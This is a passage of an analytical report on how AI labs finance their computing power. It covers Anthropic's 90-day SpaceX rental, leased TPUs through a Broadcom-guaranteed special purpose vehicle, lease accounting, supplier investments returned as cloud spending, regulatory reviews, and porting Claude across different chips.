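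Only part of the $5.0 billion was a premium over long-term prices. If short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute, for example, the premium was $2.5 billion, and Anthropic would have spent the other $2.5 billion on the same chips under a long-term contract. Anthropic also earned revenue from the capacity. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion over the quarter, and with fewer chips it would have had to turn some of that business away. The short-term compute may have earned back its cost, but the published figures don't show how much revenue came from it.

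### Planning around 90 days

As of early December 2026, Anthropic can count on the first SpaceX agreement for about four more months and the second for nearly six. Once the initial periods end, it can only ever be sure of the next 90 days.

The notice period is a serious limit for a long training run. Suppose a developer plans a 120-day run and the owner gives 90 days' notice on day 10. The developer loses the chips on day 100, with 20 days of work left. It can save a checkpoint and finish elsewhere, but only if it has another large cluster free that runs its software well. It could reduce the risk by using the rented chips for shorter experiments and keeping its longest runs on capacity with multi-year reservations.

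Anthropic uses the SpaceX chips mainly to run inference for Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. This work is easier to move because Anthropic can shift requests to other chips gradually, but it still needs other chips to be available. Ninety days' notice is enough time to change usage limits or prices, but far too little to build a data center. It is also shorter than the multi-year contracts Anthropic offers its business customers, so Anthropic would be unwise to rely on SpaceX's chips alone to serve them.

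The risk of a shortage is greatest in the spring and summer of 2027. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the first block of capacity in April and the second by the end of May. Some replacements should arrive in time, including nearly a gigawatt that Amazon is due to add by the end of 2026, but others may not. Anthropic expects a first gigawatt of AMD chips in the first half of 2027 and about 400 megawatts from the data-center company TeraWulf late in the year. The 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom only start to come online in 2027.

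A gap in computing capacity could be large. Robonomics estimates that Anthropic's June terms came to about $25 billion per gigawatt-year, and Google's to at least $44 billion. At those rates, $3.1 billion a month pays for roughly 0.8 to 1.5 gigawatts, or about 15 to 30 percent of the 5 gigawatts that Parekh attributes to Anthropic for 2026. Losing that much at once would probably force Anthropic to bring back tight usage limits, delay research or rent elsewhere at an even higher price.

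New capacity is also often late, and some of Anthropic's suppliers have not yet raised the money to build it. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies with no substantial revenue besides AI data centers. SpaceX competes with those companies, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, though, Anthropic may need SpaceX for longer than it planned.

If Anthropic ends the deal, it can avoid a gap in computing power by waiting until the new chips are working before it gives notice. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first, because SpaceX is expensive and the easiest supplier to leave.

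### Why both sides accepted the terms

The 90-day clause limits Anthropic's losses if demand falls short of its forecast, because it can stop paying SpaceX within months, which it can't do with its large cloud suppliers. This makes a high hourly price more tolerable. Renting a chip for one year at $3.30 an hour costs less in total than renting one for three years at $1.50, and is the better deal for a customer that expects to have cheaper chips by the second year.

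The deal also made Anthropic dependent on a competitor whose owner had recently called it "misanthropic and evil". The site Anthropic took over had a poor environmental record. Willison notes that the gas turbines that powered Colossus initially ran without Clean Air Act permits.

SpaceX earned money from chips it was not using and kept the option of taking them back for Grok. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), and Customer B supplied about two-thirds of that. The deals also gave investors a new source of revenue to value just before SpaceX sold its shares.

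SpaceX also cited the short notice period when US securities regulators asked whether it should publish the Anthropic contract, as companies must if their business depends substantially on it. It said that a contract either side could end in 90 days did not create such dependence, and that it could "easily" redeploy the chips to other customers, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That argument has weakened since June, after a quarter in which one customer supplied a third of SpaceX's revenue.

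SpaceX bears the opposite risk to Anthropic's. Its chips will last for years, but it can count on only a few months of rent. If Anthropic and Google both left in the spring of 2027, SpaceX would lose about $4 billion a month in rent and have to find new customers or use the chips itself. As with Oracle, that would be much harder if demand for AI had fallen.

The notice clause therefore gives each company a way to reopen the price when chip supply changes. SpaceX can threaten to leave unless Anthropic pays more if chips become scarcer in 2027, and Anthropic can demand a discount if they become plentiful. In practice, the two companies may renegotiate the monthly fee whenever the market changes, even though it is fixed through 2029.

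## Anthropic Direct: leasing chips and sites instead of buying a cloud service

Anthropic wants to replace costly short-term capacity, such as the chips it rents from SpaceX, through a program it calls Anthropic Direct. A cloud company charges one price for the building, power, chips and staff. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic instead leases the chips itself and has other companies run them in data centers dedicated to its use. Forlini reports that the lease payments total $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. That is slightly more than Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google, its largest cloud contract.

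Anthropic's partners secure the land, power and buildings and operate the data centers. The filing names Fluidstack as one partner, according to Global Data Center Hub. The first site opened in 2026. Forlini dates the first agreements to around September 30, but the program must be older, since Broadcom agreed in March to finance some of the chip rent.

Anthropic commits to buildings early and puts off larger chip commitments "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Buildings and power take longest to arrange, and a lab that waits to order chips can choose newer ones. Global Data Center Hub argues that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. But chips differ in how much power and cooling they need, so the choice narrows once designers have settled the building's power and cooling.

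### How the $35 billion vehicle works

In June 2026, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced a platform to finance chips for AI labs, as Apollo (2026) described. Its first deal was worth $35 billion and pays for more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity at Fluidstack sites, according to the law firm Kirkland (2026). The money goes through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold these chips and the debt that paid for them. The arrangement has five steps:

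1. Investors lend to the vehicle, and Atlas SP Partners, a part of Apollo, puts in $0.8 billion of its own and becomes the owner.
2. The vehicle uses the money to buy TPUs.
3. It leases the TPUs to Anthropic, and the lease starts when the data center is ready for them.
4. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders over five years.
5. If Anthropic stops paying for a certain period, the vehicle sells the chips. If the sale raises too little to repay the senior notes, Broadcom pays the difference.

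The table follows 董's report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *标杆“芯片融资”交易*.

| Money in the vehicle | Amount | Return | Provider | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Banks | Yes |
| A2 notes (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Insurers and other institutions | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Investors | No |
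| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | Atlas SP | No |

Cape Fear Advisors, working from company filings, puts Broadcom's guarantee at $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of senior notes in the table.

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle still owes $20 billion on the senior notes, and the chips sell for $12 billion. The senior lenders get the $12 billion from the sale and $8 billion from Broadcom, while the B lenders and Atlas get nothing. If the chips sold for $22 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would share the remaining $2 billion.

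The guarantee makes the debt cheaper because the senior lenders rely on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's. If the A2 notes had paid 8.5 percent, as the B notes do, interest on them would have been about $660 million higher in the first full year.

Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults and the chips fetch too little. Both would probably happen together, because Anthropic is most likely to default after a collapse in demand for AI, when used chips would also be cheap. But Broadcom's exposure falls as the rent repays the notes. According to 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*, Broadcom had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in early May, and the rating agency S&P judged that the guarantee would slightly weaken its credit. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of such guarantees in March, but he changed his mind under pressure from Nvidia, which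 was already helping its customers finance their chips.

The vehicle owns the chips and would normally take them back when the lease ends. The two Wallstreetcn reports do not mention any right for Anthropic to extend the lease or buy the chips. The rent should have repaid the notes by the end of the lease, so most of what the chips could still earn would probably go to Atlas. If the chips were then worth a tenth of their original price, that would be about $3.5 billion, more than four times what Atlas put in.

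A second vehicle followed on October 26. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a similar structure, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom again supports the lenders who have first claim on the chips, but it did not say how much of the $63 billion those lenders are providing. The two vehicles total $98 billion, so they may account for most of the $125.2 billion of lease payments.

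Broadcom also lets an Anthropic subsidiary postpone some of the quarterly fees on equipment it leases from Broadcom. Under the March agreement, the subsidiary can cover up to $42 billion of those fees with notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent during a "Breach Period", and that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. The 9 percent rate is slightly higher than the 8.5 percent on the vehicle's unguaranteed notes. At that rate, a billion dollars of rent postponed for three years would grow to about $1.31 billion.

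### Separate deals for sites, chips and power

In July 2026, Anthropic leased a site directly from TeraWulf. The 20-year lease covers about 401 megawatts in Hawesville, Kentucky, with delivery between late 2027 and early 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic has to fill the site with chips from another deal.

Anthropic's agreement for up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips could supply some of them, and would make it less dependent on Google, Amazon and Nvidia. But AMD's commitment depends on conditions that include "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms", according to the amended filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic may therefore get less than 2 gigawatts, and part of the deal may still be open to negotiation.

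Anthropic has also reportedly agreed to buy $3.4 billion of gas generators, about seven times what it spent on all property and equipment in the first half of 2026. It usually rents rather than buys, but owning generators could help it open sites before they are connected to the grid.

Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data-center agreements run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year and no cap on the fuel costs it must cover. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-center company's power contract.

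The uncapped fuel costs are a small risk relative to the cost of leasing the chips. A gas plant needs roughly 8 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas to generate a megawatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt plant running all year burns about 70 trillion BTU. A price increase of $5 per million BTU, which is steep by American standards, would add about $350 million a year, while leasing the chips in a gigawatt data center costs many times more.

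### When leased chips appear on the balance sheet

Under US accounting rules, a contract is a lease if the customer controls identifiable equipment, which means getting nearly all the benefit from it during the term and deciding how to use it. If the cloud company can freely swap the machines for others, and gains from doing so, the contract is a service. A lab records the cost of a service as it uses the service, and reports future payments only in the notes to its accounts.

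A lease of more than a year goes on the balance sheet once the chips are available. The lab records its right to use the chips as an asset and the present value of the rent it still owes as a liability. A lease that closely resembles a purchase is a finance lease, typically because it covers most of the chips' useful life or because the rent covers nearly all of their price. Other leases are operating leases.

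Suppose some chips cost $1 billion and a lab pays $230 million at the end of each year for five years to use them. At 6 percent interest, those payments are worth about $969 million today.

| | Cloud service | Operating lease | Finance lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's balance sheet at the start | Nothing | $969 million asset and liability | $969 million asset and liability |
| Lab's expense in year 1 | $230 million | $230 million | $252 million |
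| Lab's expense in year 5 | $230 million | $230 million | $207 million |
| Supplier's balance sheet | The chips | The chips | A claim to future rent |

The example's terms would make the contract a finance lease. The other two columns show how the lab would record the same payments if the contract failed those tests. In all three cases the lab could have the same chips in the same building, so its accessible compute would be the same. But an analyst who judges ownership by the balance sheet would count the chips as the lab's under a finance lease, even though the lessor still has legal title.

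Anthropic's five-year TPU leases look like finance leases, because the rent is meant to repay almost the whole cost of the chips. Companies often expect AI chips to last five or six years, so the leases probably cover most of the chips' useful life too. If they are finance leases, leasing will make Anthropic's operating profit look better than renting the same chips from a cloud company at the same price would. In the example, $58 million of the first year's expense is interest, which companies subtract after calculating operating profit.

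As of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started and were not yet on its balance sheet. They begin between 2026 and 2028, according to Global Data Center Hub, so Anthropic's reported liabilities are likely to rise sharply even if it signs nothing new.

Anthropic's accountants also have to decide whether to include the vehicle that owns the TPUs in the company's accounts. Anthropic would have to include the vehicle's chips and debt if it controlled the vehicle's main decisions and bore a significant share of its gains or losses. Atlas's ownership and Broadcom's guarantee make that less likely.

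### OpenAI's own chips and sites

OpenAI is developing a custom chip with Broadcom (Fortune, October 2025). In June 2026, Broadcom told investors it had a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, as part of a 10-gigawatt agreement running to 2029 (Moomoo, *Broadcom Q2 2026 earnings conference call*, 2026). The 10-gigawatt agreement is almost certainly the one with OpenAI. The other 8.7 gigawatts may depend on later orders.

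The Broadcom platform is also meant for OpenAI, so a financing vehicle could buy chips that OpenAI designed and lease them to it. Lenders might find that riskier than the TPU deal, because few other companies would have software for OpenAI's chips, and selling them after a default might raise little. Broadcom or someone else would probably have to guarantee more of the debt, or OpenAI would have to pay higher interest.

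OpenAI is also leasing sites directly. Its 10-gigawatt campus lease from SB Energy is about 25 times the size of Anthropic's lease from TeraWulf. At Abilene, by contrast, Oracle holds the lease and buys the chips. The SB Energy lease could give OpenAI more choice of chips, but OpenAI or another company would still have to pay for them.

### Gains and losses compared with a cloud contract

Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages" from leasing directly, in part because it would no longer pay a cloud company's profit margin. A rough estimate supports this. If Anthropic repaid the first vehicle's $35.3 billion in equal yearly payments over five years at 6 percent, it would pay about $8.4 billion a year for a gigawatt of chips. Land, buildings and utilities would add about $1.2 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt, spread over 20 years at 8 percent.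 Electricity for the computing equipment would add roughly $0.7 billion a year at $80 per megawatt-hour.

The total is $10.3 billion per gigawatt-year, about 23 percent less than the $13.3 billion implied by OpenAI's contract with Oracle. Cooling, repairs and the operator's fee would reduce the saving. Part of the saving may come from using TPUs rather than Nvidia chips, which Anthropic could also do through Google's cloud. OpenAI's Trainium contract with Amazon appears to cost far less than either, so a cloud company that designs its own chips may still be cheaper than a direct lease.

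Direct leasing gives Anthropic little extra freedom to reassign chips, because a developer with reserved cloud capacity already decides what runs on it. The larger gain is that a competitor no longer controls which of Anthropic's buildings opens first or who gets the space in it. Anthropic still depends partly on Google, which helps design the TPUs and has backed Anthropic's leases at five data-center sites, according to 张.

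In exchange, Anthropic takes on more of the construction risk. A cloud company has to bring the chips, building and power together before it can deliver anything. With separate contracts, a late building can delay the use of chips that are ready. Anthropic does not start paying rent on the TPUs until the site can take them, but it has to find other capacity in the meantime. The amended filing warns that if its partners' financing becomes unavailable or more expensive, they may deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

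Obsolete chips are a risk under either arrangement. A five-year lease and a five-year take-or-pay cloud contract both oblige the lab to keep paying even if much better chips appear in year three. The site and power agreements are a greater burden because they last longer. If demand for AI fell in the early 2030s, Anthropic could let its chip leases expire, but it would owe rent in Hawesville until the late 2040s unless it found another tenant or negotiated an exit.

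## Investments paid back as cloud spending

OpenAI and Anthropic have paid part of their computing bills with money from their suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each invested in a lab that had agreed to buy computing power from them, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD have made related deals with labs that use their chips. These investments let the labs rent chips before they had enough revenue to pay for them. They also make it harder to tell how much of the demand for AI computing comes from people who use AI.

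AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing power, at their maximum values. OpenAI and Anthropic signed about 89 percent of that as buyers. Roughly $550 billion of the total goes to Microsoft and Amazon, which have invested in both labs.

### How an investment becomes computing power

With cloud credits, a supplier lets the lab use its cloud up to a certain value and receives shares in return. The lab gets no cash and cannot use the credits with any other supplier.

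More often, the supplier invests cash and the lab separately promises to buy cloud services from it. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study of the early partnerships, calls this "circular spending". According to press reports summarized in the study, Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon after Amazon's first $4 billion investment, and at least $3 billion with Google, which had invested $2.55 billion. These early commitments were at least as large as the investments, though Anthropic would spend the money over several years and on computing power it needed anyway.

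Suppliers can also release their money in stages. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Google's further financing depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money if revenue falls short. So if demand for Claude fell, Anthropic could lose access to Google's money just when it needed cash to pay its minimum cloud bills.

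Amazon made part of its early investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. $6.2 billion of the loans remain because converting them would have taken Amazon above its 12 percent ownership cap. The loans carry no interest. Zinner explains that when they fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

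Warrants usually move value the other way, from the supplier to the customer. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets, the highest of which is $600. At that price all the shares would be worth $96 billion. Servers and networks for 6 gigawatts would cost about $156 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt, so OpenAI could in principle recover more than half of that cost by selling its AMD shares. AMD pays no cash for the shares it issues, but its other shareholders then own a smaller part of the company.

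### What $5 billion buys, and what the supplier records

If a supplier invests $5 billion and the lab spends all of it on computing power at $2 per H100e-hour, the lab gets:

$5 billion ÷ $2 = 2.5 billion H100e-hours

2.5 billion ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 285,000 H100e for one year

That is about the size of Colossus 1. The same $5 billion would rent about 476,000 H100e for a year at the $1.20 an hour implied by OpenAI's contract with Oracle, but only about 173,000 at the $3.30 an hour Anthropic was paying SpaceX in June.

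The supplier's accounts depend on the cost of providing the computing power. The table uses an arbitrary figure of $3.5 billion for chips, power and staff, on the assumption that the supplier pays all of it within the year.

| Event | Supplier's cash | Supplier's operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| It buys shares in the lab | −$5.0 billion | No effect |
| The lab buys a year of cloud services | +$5.0 billion | +$5.0 billion (revenue) |
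| It pays for chips, power and staff | −$3.5 billion | −$3.5 billion (cost) |
| Total for the year | −$3.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |

The supplier reports $5 billion of revenue and a $1.5 billion profit, although no outside customer has paid it anything. It also holds $5 billion of shares that in effect cost it $3.5 billion. If the lab failed, the supplier would write off the full $5 billion, but its loss over the whole period would be $3.5 billion. During a shortage, the shares in effect cost it $5 billion, because it could have rented the same chips to someone else for that amount.

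Under US accounting rules, if a supplier pays more for a customer's shares than they are worth, the excess counts as a discount to the customer and reduces the supplier's revenue. AMD likewise has to subtract the value of OpenAI's warrants from the revenue it records on the chips it sells to OpenAI.

Most of the gains so far have come from rising share prices. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes, and it valued its position at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors found that this consisted of $146.2 billion in notes and $92.5 billion in nonvoting shares. Amazon reports increases in these values as income, even though it has sold nothing. In one quarter, its Anthropic shares accounted for most of a $12.3 billion gain.

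Anthropic has to record the same notes as a debt, so it books a loss when its own value rises. These losses came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and account for most of the net loss in its prospectus. Anthropic values the notes at $15.7 billion less than Amazon does. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is large enough that it instead records a share of OpenAI's profits and losses.

### The main deals

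Announced investments are often larger than what the investor has paid, and several have changed since.

| Investor and lab | First announced | Later payments and changes | Lab's spending with the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13.75 billion, 2019 to 2024 | Stake of roughly 27% after OpenAI's 2025 conversion | $250 billion of Azure services |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion, 2023 to 2024 | $5 billion in April 2026, and up to $20 billion more | At least $110.0 billion |
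| Google in Anthropic | $2.55 billion by late 2023 | About $10.0 billion in 2026, and up to $20 billion more | At least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, November 2025 | Partly paid by February 2026 | At least $44.9 billion |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, November 2025 | Partly paid by February 2026 | Up to 1 GW of Nvidia systems at first |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion, February 2026 | $15 billion first, $35 billion under certain conditions | $138 billion |
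| Nvidia in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, September 2025 | $30 billion in the February 2026 round, then a $105 billion guarantee | Nvidia chips, mostly through cloud companies |
| AMD and OpenAI | Warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, October 2025 | OpenAI earns them in stages | 6 GW of AMD chips |

The $13.75 billion for Microsoft includes money it had promised but not yet paid. Microsoft described $13 billion of it in a filing as "total funding commitments", and later reported that it had paid $11.6 billion of this by September 2025.

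Amazon's figures are easier to reconcile. The $8 billion, the $5 billion and the further $20 billion that Fortune reported add up to $33 billion. Amazon lists $18 billion as invested, and Anthropic can still draw $15 billion, which gives the same total. Amazon has therefore probably already paid $5 billion of the $20 billion.

Anthropic had drawn none of Google's additional money by the end of June 2026. Zinner puts the maximum at $20 billion, and it falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares in the IPO. Rijo puts the conditional money at $30 billion, possibly because he counts the option separately.

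Nvidia's plans for OpenAI have changed most. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill the new data centers with millions of Nvidia chips (Smith, 2025, *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*). The agreement was only a letter of intent, and five months later Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round instead. In July 2026 the press reported $600 billion of Nvidia financing for OpenAI. The companies instead signed a $105 billion guarantee in August, according to *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026). Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI failed to, so the guarantee should not be added to Nvidia's investments.

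The suppliers' money now covers a much smaller share of what the labs have promised to spend. Amazon's first investment matched Anthropic's minimum commitment, but its full $33 billion investment is only 30 percent of the $110 billion Anthropic has now committed. For Amazon's deal with OpenAI, the share is about 36 percent. The labs will have to get the rest from customers, lenders or other investors.

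### The FTC study and the merger reviews

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to hand over information about their partnerships. It used a legal power that lets it study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff reviewed internal documents from the period up to September 2024 and published their findings a year after the orders. They blacked out many passages and often didn't name the company. They cautioned that the study was not a formal legal or economic analysis.

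At least one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled the investments and the cloud spending, but internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as connected. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another thought it was taking little risk, since it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if the lab ran out of money. The labs also got some discounts much larger than those the cloud companies advertised, though the staff did not compare them with what other large customers had negotiated.

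The investors' rights over the labs varied. At least one cloud company got advance notice of important decisions, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. One lab effectively could not release a new model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud. Several agreements restricted what the labs could share with other cloud companies. Some of the companies had considered whether the investor might buy the lab outright.

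The cloud companies saw their partners' confidential financial results, and at least one received customer counts and weekly revenue trends. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. Another had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. All three cloud companies were also developing competing models.

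Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported the report only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). He became chairman three days later.

The study is the best public evidence of what the companies wanted from these deals, because it relies on their internal documents. But its evidence predates the end of Microsoft's exclusivity and nearly all of the spending commitments now in force, so some of the terms it describes have probably lapsed.

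Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether the same three partnerships were mergers it could investigate and decided that none were. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell below the legal thresholds, which at the time included £70 million of UK turnover. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. Microsoft's case was closer. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power.

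These decisions were about jurisdiction, so the CMA did not rule on whether the partnerships harmed competition. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's UK sales are very likely above that by now, which would remove one obstacle to reviewing a new deal. The investor would still need to gain more influence than it already had, which the nonvoting shares and ownership caps make less likely.

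In November 2024, as part of its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

### How the money narrows a lab's choice of supplier

An investment influences where a lab rents chips only if the lab cannot easily raise the money elsewhere. In 2023, few other investors would have given Anthropic billions of dollars, so an offer from Amazon that came with a cloud contract was hard to refuse. Anthropic has since raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so the $15 billion still available from Amazon is a weak reason to choose Amazon's chips. Anthropic would also have to give Amazon shares or notes in exchange,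 so the money is not a discount on the chips.

AMD's warrants are a stronger incentive because OpenAI pays almost nothing for the shares. If AMD split the shares equally across the 6 gigawatts, each gigawatt would earn OpenAI about 27 million shares, worth $16 billion at AMD's highest target price. A rival chip maker would have to cut its price by a similar amount to win the last gigawatt from AMD. At lower share prices OpenAI would earn fewer shares, each worth less, so Nvidia would find it easier to compete.

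The contracts signed alongside these investments can restrict a lab long after it has spent the money. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, meaning Anthropic can leave them only if the supplier fails to meet its obligations. That total includes Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cancellation terms of most of OpenAI's contracts are not public.

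Working together on chips can also tie a lab to its investor. Anthropic helps Amazon design future versions of Trainium, and the more Anthropic's engineers adapt Claude to those chips, the more work it would take to leave Amazon. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

Anthropic has limited this dependence by taking money from competing suppliers. Google's and Microsoft's investments gave it reasons to use chips other than Amazon's, but each new investment also came with a large spending commitment.

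### Do circular deals inflate demand?

Smith noted in October 2025 that almost every article warning of an AI bust mentioned these deals. Critics argue that a supplier can create its own sales by funding its customers. In November 2026, *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) applied this argument to Amazon and Google. Baker does not object to a company investing in a promising customer, but points out that much of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google comes from them "directly or indirectly". The indirect part is money from other investors, who were more willing to back Anthropic because Amazon and Google already had.

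The sales then help justify more construction. A cloud company with a large order from a lab can borrow against that order and buy more chips, and the chip maker can invest its profits in the lab. By Francis' count, Nvidia's stakes in its customers were worth $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Part of that increase comes from rising valuations, which depend on investors' belief in the demand.

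Central banks have also begun to worry about this. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". In November 2026, the US Federal Reserve pointed to chip makers that both own shares in AI companies and guarantee the resale value of their chips. According to the Chinese news outlet Yicai, the Fed thinks these chip makers could lose much more in a downturn than their balance-sheet debts suggest. If a lab failed, its supplier could lose its investment and a large customer at once, and might also have to pay out on its guarantees.

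Defenders of these deals reply that the labs get computing power they need. Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on the chips they rent, both have been short of capacity, and businesses and individuals pay to use the models. In a sham deal, by contrast, two companies pass cash back and forth to make their sales look larger, and neither needs what it buys. It is also not unusual for a supplier to help finance a fast-growing customer. If enough outside customers eventually pay for the computing power, the early investment will only have brought forward demand that was going to exist anyway.

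The two sides could test this by comparing a lab's revenue from outside customers with its computing bill. Zinner calculates that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, so customers could have paid for at most half of that bill. A year later, this spending was about $9.0 billion, or 55 percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue.

Some of that revenue may be circular, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Claude for their own use as well as reselling it. Sales through their cloud marketplaces made up 48 percent of revenue. Without those sales, the remaining $8.5 billion would still have covered about 95 percent of the computing bill. Excluding all marketplace sales probably removes too much, since most of the buyers are presumably ordinary businesses, but the remainder may still include Claude that the cloud companies bought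 directly.

Anthropic's cash is also evidence against the charge. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so in its whole history it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned. Amazon and Google had invested at least $28 billion by then, so most of their money has not been needed to pay for chips so far.

OpenAI's position is less clear because it has not published a prospectus. If its revenue grew at a steady rate from about $2 billion a year at the end of 2023 to $20 billion a year two years later, it took in about $12 billion in 2025, roughly three-quarters of its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill. It also had to pay its staff, so it relied on investors to cover the gap. Some of them, such as SoftBank, were not selling it chips at the time, so only part of the gap was covered by investors that were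 also its suppliers.

Revenue from customers is also imperfect evidence. Some of Anthropic's customers are start-ups that pay for Claude with their own investors' money, and they would buy less if that funding stopped. It would help to know how much revenue comes from established companies, whether those companies renew their contracts at full price, and how much of the rented chips' capacity is used. The labs have published little of this.

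For Anthropic, the charge of circular finance fits early 2025 much better than 2026. But its larger commitments are still ahead. Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, while its obligations before the end of 2030 average more than $100 billion a year. According to Francis, the consulting firm Bain estimates that AI would need to earn $6 trillion a year by 2031 to sustain the construction now planned, and that present uses could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. If revenue falls well short of what is needed, the suppliers will have to decide whether to lend their customers more money or accept that they have built too much.

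## Running Claude on three kinds of chip

Anthropic rents from competing suppliers, so Claude has to run on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic also uses some AMD GPUs and has ordered many more. It can't treat all these chips as one pool, because software written for one chip may run slowly on another, give slightly different answers or not run at all, even if both count as the same number of H100e. Portability is how readily a developer can move the same model and code between kinds of chip.

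### From the model down to the chip

A developer uses a framework, such as PyTorch or Google's JAX, to describe a model as a series of mathematical operations. A compiler translates these operations into instructions for a particular chip. For the steps that take the most time, engineers often bypass the compiler and write kernels, small programs that directly control the chip's memory and arithmetic. A communication library moves results between chips.

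| Level | Nvidia GPUs | Google TPUs | Amazon Trainium | Work needed to move a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch | PyTorch, JAX | Small changes to the model, more to the code around it |
| Compiler | Often optional | XLA | Neuron | New settings, and new code where the compiler does badly |
| Kernels | CUDA, Triton | Pallas | NKI | Rewriting almost all of them |
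| Communication | NCCL | Part of XLA | Part of Neuron | A new plan for which chips exchange what |
| Number formats | Many, including TF32 | Mainly 16-bit and 8-bit for matrices | Mainly 16-bit and 8-bit for matrices | New accuracy tests |

On Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch can run operations one at a time with ready-made kernels. XLA and Neuron usually compile a large part of the program in advance, so they can plan its memory use, but they work best when every array has a fixed size. Users' requests vary in length, so engineers either pad them to a standard length or write a kernel that handles different lengths. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026) describes such a kernel for TPUs, written in Pallas. A separate compiler called Mosaic compiles the kernel outside XLA's usual process.

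Kernels take the most rewriting, because each depends on the details of one chip. Even two GPUs of similar design can need different kernels. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 will probably run badly on AMD's chips. AMD's tools can translate most Nvidia code automatically, but the result is often slow.

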